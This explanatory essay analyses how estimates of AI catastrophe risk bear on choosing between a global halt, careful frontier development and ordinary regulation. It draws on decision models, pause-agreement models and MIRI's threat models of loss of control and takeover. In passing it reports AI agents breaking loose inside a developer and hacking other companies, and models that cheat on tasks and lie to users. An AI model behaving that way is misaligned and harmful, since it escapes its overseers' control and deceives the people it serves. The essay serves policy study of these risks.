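# How the level of AI catastrophe risk bears on the choice between halting AI and developing it carefully

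## The claim that different risk levels call for different strategies

A catastrophe estimate is a stated probability that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. People in the field usually call it p(doom), and for years they discussed it mostly among themselves. That changed in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers or users intend), publicly backed him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Coxon's post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*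 (2026).

Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon had not said how to respond to a number like that. A common answer is that the right response depends on how big the number is. If catastrophe is very likely, the world should stop building more capable AI. If the danger is real but moderate, careful people should build the technology themselves and learn how to make it safe. If the danger is remote, the law can treat AI much as it treats everything else. On this view, each risk regime, meaning a range of catastrophe estimates, has its own strategy.

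The strategies need exact definitions because people use words like "pause" and "regulate" loosely. Under a global halt, governments enforce an international ban on developing more capable AI until they judge it safe to resume. Safety-focused participation means building frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, to do safety research on them and influence how other developers build theirs. Ordinary regulation means applying to AI the kinds of law that governments use for other technologies, such as liability, product standards, disclosure and sector rules. A company can practise safety-focused participation under ordinary regulation but not under a global halt, because the halt forbids developing more capable systems. The sharpest choice is therefore between halting and continuing development, and if the claim is right, the size of the risk estimate should matter most to that choice.

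### What the number measures

Two people who both put the risk of AI catastrophe at 10% may mean different things. Some mean that everyone dies, while others, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out, include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. The definition can greatly change the estimate, as a debate from November 2025 shows. The host, Liron Shapira, asked Dean Ball, a policy analyst, for his p(doom), and the other debater, the physicist Max Tegmark, broke in to ask whether "a permanent 1984" would count. Ball gave a figure of about 0.01%, but only for a scenario in which AI systems take over the world and kill large numbers of people. That figure excluded tyranny, which he later named as his main fear about AI, and a society with a small ruling group and a large, nearly powerless underclass, which he said seemed very likely to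 him.

The time span matters just as much. Hubinger's figure covers ten years. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk of AI taking over or disempowering humanity looked more like 10% than 1% over the next year alone. Globaia's *How It Could Go* offers a way to put such figures on one clock. If P is the chance of disaster by some date n years away, and p is the chance in any single year, then getting through the whole period means getting through each year in turn:

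1 − P = (1 − p)ⁿ

Globaia applies this formula, with n = 75 years, to forecasts from a 2022 tournament. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, gave AI extinction a 0.38% chance by 2100, or about 1 in 20,000 a year. AI experts in the same tournament gave 3%, or about 1 in 2,500 a year. By the same arithmetic, a 10% chance over ten years is roughly 1% a year. The formula assumes that the danger is the same every year, which is a fair assumption for a dam but a poor one for AI. Christiano, for one, expects the danger to be concentrated in the period when AI systems start rapidly improving AI.

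A third difference is that some estimates assume nobody does much about the problem, while others already allow for a response. Tegmark told Shapira that he would put the chance of losing control at over 90% if companies may legally launch superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at essentially everything) and worry about lawsuits afterwards. He then described himself as quite optimistic, because he does not expect China to allow a race to build something it cannot control, and he sees more and more US security officials coming to share this worry. Christiano likewise said that his figure would be significantly higher if developers went ahead at full speed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises Christiano's position as a 50% chance of disaster in that case.

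An overall estimate of catastrophe risk can mislead anyone who uses it to choose a strategy. Suppose someone thinks unregulated AI would almost certainly be fatal, but also thinks governments will see this and stop it in time. Their overall estimate is low only because they expect a halt, so it would be absurd to conclude from it that they should oppose one.

Even when the outcome and the assumptions are held fixed, answers vary with the wording of the question. Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 and found that between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the wording. For a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", the median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean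 to 16.2%. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that in a 2022 survey from the same series, the typical respondent gave 5% for extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question was specifically about humanity losing control of advanced AI. The second figure should be lower than the first if losing control is only one of several routes to the disaster in the first question.

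*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5% when researchers asked the audience of an event at Harvard an adapted version of the 2023 question, with the word "unimpeded" added to describe AI development. The added word cannot explain the whole gap, since people who attend an event about AI risk are not a random sample, and more than two years of AI progress had passed. But nobody can say how much it does explain. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who himself puts the risk at 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess".

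### The people who hold the numbers, and what they want done

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe ranging from below 0.01%, from the AI scientist Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. At these two extremes, people's preferred strategies roughly match their estimates.

Ball, who puts the risk at 0.01%, wants governments to regulate AI mostly by reacting to harms, as they did with computers and the internet. He thinks requiring prior approval would have huge downsides and might even make AI less safe. Tegmark, who puts the risk at over 90% without regulation, wants to require prior approval, as with drugs, so that nobody may build superintelligence before it can be controlled. Even his proposal is narrower than a full global halt, because he is happy for countries to race to build powerful AI tools that they know how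 to control.

The pattern is much less clear in the middle of the range. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which builds frontier AI, said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Hubinger, whose estimate is over 10%, also works there. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reproduces posts in which he wrote that he believed the company was trying its best, but that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives extinction a probability of at least 10% and calls that figure "ridiculously high". According to Coxon, people at Anthropic carry on because they expect any rival who got there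 first to be less responsible. The claim would predict this combination of moderate figures and safety-focused participation.

However, Christiano's one-year figure is also around 10%, and he wants the companies, one of which has him on its board, to pause further progress on algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Others in the field also want to slow down. Nolan reports that more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter in July 2026 calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier work. The typical researcher's estimate is far from Tegmark's. Globaia gives a median of 10% for the most recent survey in the series, from December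 2024, double what it had been a year earlier.

People can also agree on the need for a plan when their estimates differ widely. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance, and Daniel Kokotajlo more than 50%, that AI progress would feed on itself and produce systems better than any human expert before 2029. These were forecasts of capability, not catastrophe. They agreed that the difference was not huge, and that either probability was high enough for the world to need a plan that actually makes sense.

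Some people's risk estimates do match their strategies, but this is limited evidence of how the two are related. People who think AI is a manageable technology tend to go into one kind of work, people who think it will kill everyone tend to go into another, and each group then works with colleagues who agree. A person's estimate may have led to their strategy, but it may equally be a way of expressing a commitment that came first.

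### Anthropic's three scenarios

The clearest early statement of the claim is in Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023). The company wrote that making advanced AI safe could turn out to be anything from very easy to impossible, and it divided this range into three parts.

In the optimistic scenarios, safety failures carry very little risk of catastrophe, and existing techniques are already largely enough. Anthropic's examples were reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, and Constitutional AI, which trains it to follow a written set of principles. The main remaining dangers are deliberate misuse, the effects of widespread automation, and shifts in power between countries. Anthropic expected its own work to matter least in these scenarios, though that work might speed up the benefits of AI and help policymakers with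 the wider social problems.

In the intermediate scenarios, catastrophe is possible or even plausible, and avoiding it requires a substantial scientific and engineering effort, which can succeed. Anthropic saw its main job in these scenarios as identifying the risks, finding safe ways to train powerful systems, and spreading those methods to others. It thought it had to build frontier models to do this because it expected many of the most serious problems to appear only in them.

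In the pessimistic scenarios, safety is "an essentially unsolvable problem", so nobody should develop or deploy very advanced AI. Anthropic's role would be to collect evidence that safety techniques cannot work and to warn the world's institutions so they can prevent the development of dangerous systems. In a "near-pessimistic" case, the company added, the right course might be to halt AI progress while researchers work on safety. It also wrote that everyone should act as though a pessimistic scenario might be true until there is enough evidence against it.

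Anthropic's three cases match the three strategies closely but not exactly. The pessimistic case leads to something like a global halt, and the intermediate case to safety-focused participation. For the optimistic case, Anthropic called for companies, academics and civil society to do a good deal of research on reducing harms, but it did not explicitly prescribe ordinary regulation.

In practice, Anthropic proposed a "portfolio approach", a range of research meant to be useful whichever scenario turns out to be true. The research aimed to produce better techniques for making AI safe and better ways of testing how safe a system is. In an optimistic scenario, the techniques help developers train good systems and the tests confirm that they are good. In an intermediate scenario, the techniques may avert catastrophe, and the tests would show whether they had worked. In a pessimistic scenario,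 the techniques fail, which is evidence that the problem cannot be solved, and the tests help convince everyone else of this.

Under this design, the company that stated the claim most clearly did not plan to change its own strategy with the level of risk, at least until it had evidence of what that level was. It would build frontier models in all three scenarios and find out along the way which one it was in.

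### Difficulty and probability

Anthropic's scenarios are hypotheses about whether alignment is easy, hard but achievable, or not achievable in time. The difficulty of alignment is distinct from the estimated risk of catastrophe, and either can easily vary without the other.

A catastrophe could happen even if alignment is easy, because an obedient AI will also obey someone who wants to build a biological weapon. In its optimistic scenarios, Anthropic rules out catastrophe from safety failures but still lists misuse as a danger. Humanity could also survive if alignment is impossible, provided governments stop AI development in time.

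People can give the same estimate of catastrophe and still favor different strategies. Suppose three people each put the chance at 37%. The first thinks alignment is equally likely to be easy, hard but achievable, or not achievable in time, and puts the chance of catastrophe in those cases at 1%, 20% and 90%, which average to 37%. The second is certain that alignment is hard but achievable, and reaches 37% because he expects companies to cut corners. The third is certain that nobody will solve alignment in time, so only a halt can prevent catastrophe, and gives a halt a 63% chance of happening. The first most needs to find out which scenario is true, the second wants better safety work at the frontier, and the third wants all effort to go toward a halt.

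Writers on the subject often conflate the probability of catastrophe with the difficulty of alignment. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* sorts well-known estimates by how solvable their holders think alignment is, from tractable to unsolvable. It warns against comparing the estimates directly, and the grouping is a reasonable way to arrange a chart, but it encourages readers to treat the percentage as a measure of difficulty.

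Anthropic's post gave no probabilities for its scenarios, and on the forum LessWrong a reader asked for them. A researcher at Anthropic declined to give an official distribution, but wrote that the staff's views averaged out to something close to a uniform spread over the possibilities, with little evidence so far to move them off it. The researcher did not want this to sound relaxed. A chance of about 33% that the pessimistic scenario is true would be "absolutely terrifying", and nobody should create a potentially catastrophic system without very compelling evidence against it. (By the reasoning above, a one-in-three chance of the pessimistic scenario is not a one-in-three chance of catastrophe. The true figure could be lower if the world managed to stop, or higher if the intermediate scenarios also went badly.)

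Other readers were not reassured. One said 33% was a pretty high likelihood for a scenario the company was, in effect, accelerating towards. Another argued that the portfolio hides a conflict, because fast scaling is fine if alignment is nearly solved but very dangerous if it is nearly impossible. This second objection seems right as far as it goes. A company can split its research budget between projects for easy scenarios and projects for hard ones, but it must either train a larger model or not, and the consequences will depend on which scenario is real.

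The researcher also said that more of Anthropic's research was aimed at the relatively optimistic worlds, partly because work there might raise the chance of a good outcome from, say, 20% to 30%. This counts against the simple version of the claim, because on that reasoning the choice of what to work on depends on how much the work would change the odds rather than on the odds themselves.

Should people choose a strategy by the level of risk, or only by how much difference each strategy would make? If someone puts catastrophe at 90%, should they back a global halt even when governments show little sign of accepting one? Axios compares a 10% estimate to Boeing's head of safety announcing one-in-ten odds of catastrophe for the next generation of aircraft. Why should a figure like that count as moderate, let alone as a reason to keep building? If a catastrophe would kill everyone, is a 0.01%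 risk low enough to leave to ordinary law? Anthropic warned that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist, so what evidence could persuade someone to change strategy in time? If people expect to fail whichever strategy they choose, should they plan for the world they think they are in, or for the few possible worlds where their choice could still change the outcome?

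## How a catastrophe estimate could select a strategy

To choose a strategy by how much it would change the risk, a person needs an estimate of the risk under each strategy, but p(doom) is only one number. A small model shows why this matters, using hypothetical figures chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

### Three kinds of world

Suppose the world is one of three kinds, and nobody yet knows which. In an easy world, AI causes no catastrophe under any strategy. In a middle world, the chance of catastrophe is 50% under ordinary regulation and 20% under careful development. Careful development here means that frontier developers actually do the work that safety-focused participation is meant to bring about. In a hard world, catastrophe is certain under either strategy, because nobody can make AI safe in time. These are roughly Anthropic's optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios with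 numbers added.

The remaining strategy is to try for a global halt. The attempt has a 20% chance of success, and success removes the risk entirely. If it fails, development carries on under ordinary regulation and the risk is the same as if nobody had tried.

Alice thinks there is a 40% chance that the world is easy and a 60% chance that it is middle. Under ordinary regulation, she estimates the risk of catastrophe at 60% of 50%, or 30%. Careful development lowers it to 60% of 20%, or 12%. An attempted halt fails four times in five, so it leaves four-fifths of the 30%, or 24%.

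Ben thinks the world has a 70% chance of being easy and a 30% chance of being hard. His estimate of the risk of catastrophe under ordinary regulation is also 30%. Careful development leaves it at 30%, since care doesn't reduce the risk in a hard world, and an attempted halt again lowers it to 24%.

Carla is much less worried. She gives a 99% chance to an easy world and 1% to a hard one.

| Risk of catastrophe under | Alice | Ben | Carla |
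|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regulation | 30% | 30% | 1% |
| Careful development | 12% | 30% | 1% |
| Attempted halt | 24% | 24% | 0.8% |

Alice and Ben both put p(doom) under ordinary regulation at 30%, and both expect that trying for a halt would lower it by 6 percentage points. Alice expects careful development to lower it by 18 points, while Ben expects no reduction. Alice should therefore prefer careful development, and Ben should prefer to try for a halt. They could debate whether 30% is the right figure without discovering that they disagree about how much careful development would help.

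Attempting the halt removes a fifth of Carla's risk, as it does for Ben, but her risk is only 1%, so she gains just 0.2 percentage points. She may well think the halt's drawbacks outweigh that gain.

### Weighing the gain against the cost

The general rule is to take the risk that a strategy would remove if it worked, multiply it by the chance that people manage to carry it out, and subtract the cost:

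net benefit = (chance of carrying it out × risk removed) − cost

The losses from halting AI can be compared with the risk of catastrophe only if both are measured in the same units. One way to do this is to ask how many percentage points of catastrophe risk a person would accept to avoid those losses.

The rule applies to careful development too. The figures in the table hold only if developers are careful, and competition may prevent that. If there is only a one-in-three chance that they are careful, the strategy removes 6 points for Alice instead of 18, and she has no reason to prefer it to a halt. So her preference depends on how she expects companies to behave as well as on how hard she thinks alignment is.

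*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, by the economist Charles Jones (2025), provides a way to put a dollar value on Carla's 0.2 points. It starts from the roughly $10 million that US government agencies use for the value of a life. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of US economic output per head. Carla's 0.2 points would then be worth $20,000 to each American. That is a large sum for a difference that looked negligible, and a diplomatic campaign for a halt would cost far less.

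A successful halt has a much larger downside, however, because it postpones whatever good AI would have done. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, measures this loss in lives. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from disease and ageing, which comes to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.8% of the people alive. Superintelligence might prevent many of these deaths. If it would have prevented all of them, a halt that removed Carla's 1% risk would, after about sixteen months, have lost as many lives as it saved. With Ben's 30% risk, that point would come after about forty years. The assumption is unrealistic, since even a complete cure for ageing would take years to reach everyone, and the calculation ignores people not yet born. But the calculation shows how Carla could reasonably oppose a halt that Ben supports.

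The main drawback of a halt is delay, which occurs only if the halt succeeds. For someone choosing between a halt and ordinary regulation, the chance of success therefore scales the expected benefit and the expected drawback equally, and doesn't affect which is larger. If a halt would be worth having, a 2% chance of getting one is worth pursuing, provided that the attempt takes few resources and does no harm if it fails.

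Jones's own model concerns a different decision. It assumes that somebody will build advanced AI and asks how much of national income to spend on making it less dangerous. If s is the share of income spent, the best choice satisfies

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness of spending × size of the risk × value of life

Effectiveness here means the percentage fall in the risk when spending rises by 1%, and the value of life is measured in years of consumption. With cautious values of 0.01 for effectiveness, 1% for the risk and 180 for the value of life, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so a country should spend nearly 2% of its income. Because the three factors are multiplied together, a risk ten times as large calls for the same spending if the spending is a tenth as effective.

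In the central case of Jones's more detailed solution of the model, the risk is 1%, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a full year's national income would achieve half of that reduction. The best choice is then to spend 15.8% of income every year for a decade. If the risk is 0.5% instead, the figure falls to 8.3%. Spending nothing is best mostly when the risk is low and spending would hardly reduce it, so a low estimate alone doesn't justify doing nothing.

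### How the boundaries move

The 20% chance of a successful halt is arbitrary, and changing it affects who should prefer a halt. If catastrophe risk is the only consideration, attempting a halt is better than careful development when its chance of success is greater than the share of the risk that careful development would remove. Careful development removes 18 of Alice's 30 percentage points of risk, or 60%, so she should switch to the halt only if its chance of success is above 60%. It removes none of the risk Ben estimates, so he should prefer the halt if it has any chance of success.

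For people who give some weight to all three worlds, the boundary depends on how likely they think a hard world is compared with a middle one.

| Chance that the halt succeeds | An attempted halt is better than careful development if a hard world is | It is better for anyone whose overall estimate is above |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | more than 5.5 times as likely as a middle one | 92% |
| 10% | more than 2.5 times as likely | 86% |
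| 20% | more likely than a middle one | 75% |
| 40% | more than a quarter as likely | 60% |

The overall estimate does not affect the middle column. At a 20% chance of success, someone who gives 2% to a middle world and 2% to a hard one is exactly on the boundary, with an overall estimate of 3%. Someone who gives 50% to each is also exactly on the boundary, with an overall estimate of 75%.

The right-hand column shows when the overall estimate is enough to determine the strategy. A middle world carries only a 50% risk, so an estimate of 80% or 90% requires giving a lot of weight to hard worlds, where care is useless. Above a certain level, every possible mixture of worlds favours the halt. This may partly explain why real people's estimates match their strategies best at the extremes. It is easier to infer what someone believes from a p(doom) of 99% than from one of 30%, which either Alice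 or Ben could hold.

A failed attempt to halt AI could do damage, though the argument so far has assumed it would not. Bostrom lists many ways this could happen. If calls for a pause go unheeded and no disaster follows, the public may ignore later warnings. Leading companies and officials may unite and exclude safety researchers. A pause that covers only some countries may move the work to less scrupulous developers, and one that exempts national security may move it into the military. According to *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, an international agreement could leave large amounts of computing power that are not being used to improve AI. If the agreement then collapsed, companies could turn all of it to development at once, and progress could be extremely fast.

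Suppose that a failed attempt at a halt adds a few percentage points to the risk. At a 20% chance of success, Ben still gains from trying as long as failure adds less than 7.5 points, while Carla's limit is a quarter of a point. Each limit is a quarter of the person's original estimate, so a harm of fixed size matters much more to people who start with a low estimate. If a failed campaign would add 2 points by worsening relations between the United States and China, Ben should go ahead but Carla should not. For Alice, a failure that added 10 points would raise the chance of success she needs from 60% to 70%.

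A failed attempt at a halt could also do some good. Bostrom notes that calls for a pause might lead to more funding for AI safety, as a more acceptable alternative. Suppose the world falls back on careful development, instead of ordinary regulation, whenever the halt fails. Alice's risk from attempting a halt is then 80% of 12%, or 9.6%, which is below the 12% from careful development alone. She and Ben no longer disagree, and both should want to try for a halt.

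The choice between halting AI and developing it carefully therefore depends largely on whether pursuing one hinders the other. The two clearly compete for a single engineer deciding whether to join a frontier company or campaign against it. They compete much less for a whole society, because different people can do each. But they still draw on some of the same political will, and a company racing to build the next model does little to help the campaign to stop it.

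### Published models that compare strategies

Several researchers have built more detailed models of this choice, and the overall level of risk does not settle it in any of them. *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), compares an unrestrained race with two kinds of pause. It models a leading country and a rival six months behind, from when AI can automate the engineering side of AI research until it is better than human scientists in every field. Both countries face danger from the AI models they are using and from training stronger ones, and safety research gradually reduces both dangers.

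Several of the inputs come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, in which development at full speed carries a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover. Once the rival's development is included, Gan finds an 80% chance of catastrophe if both countries race, 29% if only the leader pauses for 12 months, and 27% if both pause.

Getting the rival to agree to a one-year pause lowers the risk by only 2 percentage points. An agreement becomes valuable when a pause has to last longer, because the rival overtakes a leader that stops alone for more than 12 months. If both countries pause for 24 months, the risk falls to 7%, assuming that the first country to finish ends the danger for everyone, perhaps by using its AI for defence. If each country instead remains dangerous until it finishes its own development, the same pause leaves the risk at 79%. Gan stresses that the figures are illustrative,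 but this large difference comes from a single assumption about what happens after the pause.

In the model, a longer pause removes more risk but has a lower chance of being carried out, so the two quantities in the general rule can conflict. A longer pause is harder to sustain because computing power continues to grow while development is stopped, so a country that cheats can catch up faster and its rival has less time to respond. In Gan's main example, both countries have reason to keep to the agreement for about 19 months, which is too short for the 24-month pause. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months.

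Gan finds that two partial domestic restrictions, a monthly ceiling on risk and a ban on using the newest models for AI research, lower the leading country's own risk but raise the world's if its rival keeps racing. Both rules slow the leader late in the process, when systems are very capable and its rival can catch up.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper, holds the risk at full speed fixed at 75% and examines what else a regulator would need to know. Its hypothetical regulator promises to keep the monthly risk below a ceiling and to delay no stage of AI development by more than 12 months. To meet the ceiling, safety research must make the final model about 57 times less dangerous, which means halving the danger nearly six times. If a developer devotes all its computing power to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months and the full reduction takes about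 17. Development takes 18 months at full speed, or up to 30 with the permitted delay.

That apparently comfortable margin depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody knows. If it is half as productive as the model assumes, the halvings alone take 34 months, and no policy can meet both commitments. Gan's preferred policy cuts the risk from 75% to 8% at the lowest productivity at which it works, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have got from AI services over five years. Two people who agree on 75% could therefore disagree about whether a one-year slowdown is enough, because one expects safety research to be more productive than the other does.

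Bostrom's timing model also depends on the rate of safety progress, and in a less obvious way. It begins with a simple choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. If a successful launch raises people's remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, and a failed one kills everybody, then launching increases life expectancy whenever

(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97%. Bostrom then allows the risk to fall as safety research continues, and works out how long to wait. A higher initial risk generally justifies a longer delay. But very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an earlier launch, because in the first case a short wait is enough and in the second there is little to wait for. The longest delays come in between. Never launching is best only if the initial risk is extremely high and safety research makes almost no progress.

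The 97% figure depends heavily on counting only people alive today. Anyone who cares about future generations has far more to lose from extinction and little to lose from a delay, and Bostrom leaves that perspective for later work. In the earlier *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and found that selfish people should accept a higher risk. As Bostrom summarises Binder's rule, the time to launch is when another year of research would raise the chance of a safe launch by no more, proportionally, than the chance that other dangers destroy civilisation in that year. If that chance is 0.1%, it is worth waiting as long as the year of research raises the chance of a safe launch by more than a thousandth of its current value. Again, the rule depends mainly on how quickly the risk is changing.

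The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reach a similar conclusion in *AI Survival Stories*. They describe four ways humanity could survive: AI may run into a technical barrier, governments may ban further progress, powerful AI may have goals that leave humanity alone, or people may reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. Catastrophe requires all four to fail. Its probability is therefore the chance that the first fails, times the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on. Very different sets of numbers can give the same overall probability, and each way of surviving calls for different work. The philosophers conclude that the best strategy depends on which ways are most likely and how far people can change those likelihoods.

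Cappelen and colleagues also point out a conflict that the three-world model leaves out. They think a ban is most likely to follow a serious AI accident, so safety work that prevents accidents may also prevent the ban. Someone counting on a ban may therefore have reason to prefer rules that make companies pay for harm afterwards over licences that companies need in advance. On this argument, a person with a very high catastrophe estimate could end up supporting a form of ordinary regulation, so risk regimes would not match strategies as neatly as the model suggests. The effect may be tiny for any particular accident, and they do not say that people should let accidents happen.

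### When one number is enough

Doctors do sometimes choose a treatment from a single risk figure. The method comes from a model by Pauker and Kassirer that is widely known in medical decision-making. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, adapt it to patients who already have a condition and may suffer a further event, such as another blood clot. The doctor should treat if the risk without treatment is higher than

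harm of the treatment / share of the risk it removes

Suppose a drug prevents 80% of clots but causes equally serious bleeding in 4% of patients. The drug prevents more harm than it causes if a patient's risk of another clot is above a threshold of 5%, which is 4% divided by 0.8. A patient with a 10% risk should therefore take the drug, and one with a 3% risk should not. Patients who fear bleeding more than clots can give bleeding more weight, which raises the threshold.

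This works because Djulbegovic and colleagues assume that a treatment removes the same share of the risk from high-risk and low-risk patients. They think this assumption holds for most medical interventions, and doctors can check it in trials. Nobody can run trials of a global halt, and the assumption is false for Alice and Ben, since careful development removes 60% of her risk and none of his.

The common claim that low, moderate and high levels of AI risk each call for a different strategy could be correct if each strategy removed a fixed share of the risk and had fixed drawbacks. Suppose, as an illustration, that careful development always removes 40% of the risk that remains under ordinary regulation, and that its drawbacks are as bad as 2 percentage points of catastrophe risk. Suppose also that an attempted halt always removes 60%, after allowing for the chance that it fails, and that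 its drawbacks are as bad as 12 points. Then ordinary regulation is best when the risk is below 5%, careful development is best between 5% and 50%, and the halt is best above 50%.

This result requires everyone to agree on the share of the risk that each strategy removes, and that share must not depend on where the risk comes from. They must also agree on how bad each strategy's downsides are, including how much weight to give to future generations. The halt must remove more risk than careful development, even after allowing for the chance that it fails, or it won't be worth its greater downsides at any level of risk. Everyone's estimate must also assume the same response to the danger. Otherwise, Alice might state 12% because she expects developers to be careful, and so seem to belong in a different regime from Ben.

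The assumption about shares is the hardest to accept, because people who disagree about AI risk often disagree about what would reduce it. An estimate of 10%, close to what many researchers give, could come from a 20% chance of a middle world or a 10% chance of a hard one. Careful development would cut the risk to 4% in the first case and leave it at 10% in the second, while an attempted halt would bring it to 8% in both. To know which strategy a person's beliefs support, one needs their estimate of the risk under each strategy.

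## The case for a global halt under very high risk

People who put the risk of catastrophe at 90% usually believe that careful development by the leading AI developers won't help, because somebody will build superintelligence before anyone learns to align it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) gives the fullest account of what to do if they are right. Barnett and Scher work on the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, and speak for the team rather than the whole institute.

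Proponents of a global halt argue that AI companies may build superintelligence within years and, judging by progress so far, will not know how to control its goals. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would probably kill everyone, no matter which company or country built it. If one careful developer holds back, another will build superintelligence a little later. They conclude that only a halt that binds everyone would lower the risk much.

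### Whether the premises hold

The case for a halt depends mostly on the claim that nobody will solve alignment in time. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, defend this claim from how AI models are made. Developers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Nobody can read the model's goals from those numbers or edit them to give it different goals. Developers have also failed at much easier versions of the problem. Users can still trick models into giving answers that the developer tried to block, and models still cheat on tasks and lie to their users. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, give the more alarming example of AI agents that started breaking loose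 inside OpenAI in May 2026 and were hacking other companies by July.

This is good evidence that current methods are unreliable, but weaker evidence about how long better ones will take to develop. Barnett and Scher say that nobody knows exactly how hard alignment is and that it may need decades of work.

Solving the problem might take much less time if AI systems did the research themselves, as some of the companies are counting on. Scher and colleagues doubt this. The first systems able to do research at a human level may not be good enough to solve the problem quickly, and more capable ones would be more dangerous to build. The early systems would also have to be trustworthy already, or people would have to get honest work out of untrustworthy ones. Still, Scher and colleagues accept that the plan, which they call an irresponsible gamble, might work if companies were much more cautious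 than they are today. Someone who gives automated research an even chance of success can't also say that careful development does nothing to reduce the risk.

The claim that a pause by only one or two countries would achieve little also depends on how long alignment will take. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but did not enforce the pause elsewhere, the next developer might need a couple of years to catch up. Those delays would be valuable if alignment were a few months from completion, and nearly worthless only if it were decades away.

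### How MIRI came to favour a halt

MIRI took a bleak view of AI for years without making a halt its main aim. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they believed greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that this belief was wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. It concentrated on alignment's theoretical foundations from 2013 and started a more engineering-heavy programme in 2017. By the end of 2020 its leaders thought that programme had largely failed, and in 2022 Yudkowsky published an essay that came close to conceding defeat.

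In 2023 MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research and began working for an international agreement to stop progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Its hopes for a technical solution had fallen further, and OpenAI's latest models had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. The public and politicians were also taking the danger more seriously than MIRI had thought they would. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Chuck Schumer, then the US Senate majority leader, opened a forum on AI by asking the guests for their p(doom).

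MIRI still thought that policy work would very probably fail, but that everything else was even more likely to fail. One of its researchers disagreed, and expected to achieve more by persuading decision-makers at AI companies than by hoping for strong regulation within a few years.

This history fits poorly with the idea that a very high risk estimate leads directly to support for a halt. MIRI was, if anything, slightly less pessimistic in 2023 than in 2022. It changed its strategy because it had changed its mind about which kind of work was more likely to succeed.

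### Four trajectories

Barnett and Scher describe four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. They judge each by how well it avoids four disasters: humanity losing control of AI, misuse by terrorists or reckless people, war between great powers, and "lock-in", in which the world gets stuck under something like a permanent dictatorship. The ratings below are theirs.

| Trajectory | What has to go right | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
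|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Countries agree to a long halt and manage to enforce it | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | The US keeps its lead, avoids war, aligns superintelligence in a hurry and uses it to control rival projects | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | Alignment is fairly easy, and defences keep pace with new weapons | High | High | Medium | Medium |
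| Threat of Sabotage | Rivals can see each other's projects and wreck them in time | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

In the US National Project, the American government takes over or closely directs AI development, as it did with the atomic bomb. It races to superintelligence and uses that advantage to stop everyone else. Barnett and Scher think this could go wrong at almost every stage. Spies could steal the technology, China could threaten war, and the people in charge could use the system to seize power at home. Racing also leaves little time to notice that a model is misaligned. According to MIRI's *Summary*, even a country that won the race would not keep its advantage, because the AI systems would end up with the power.

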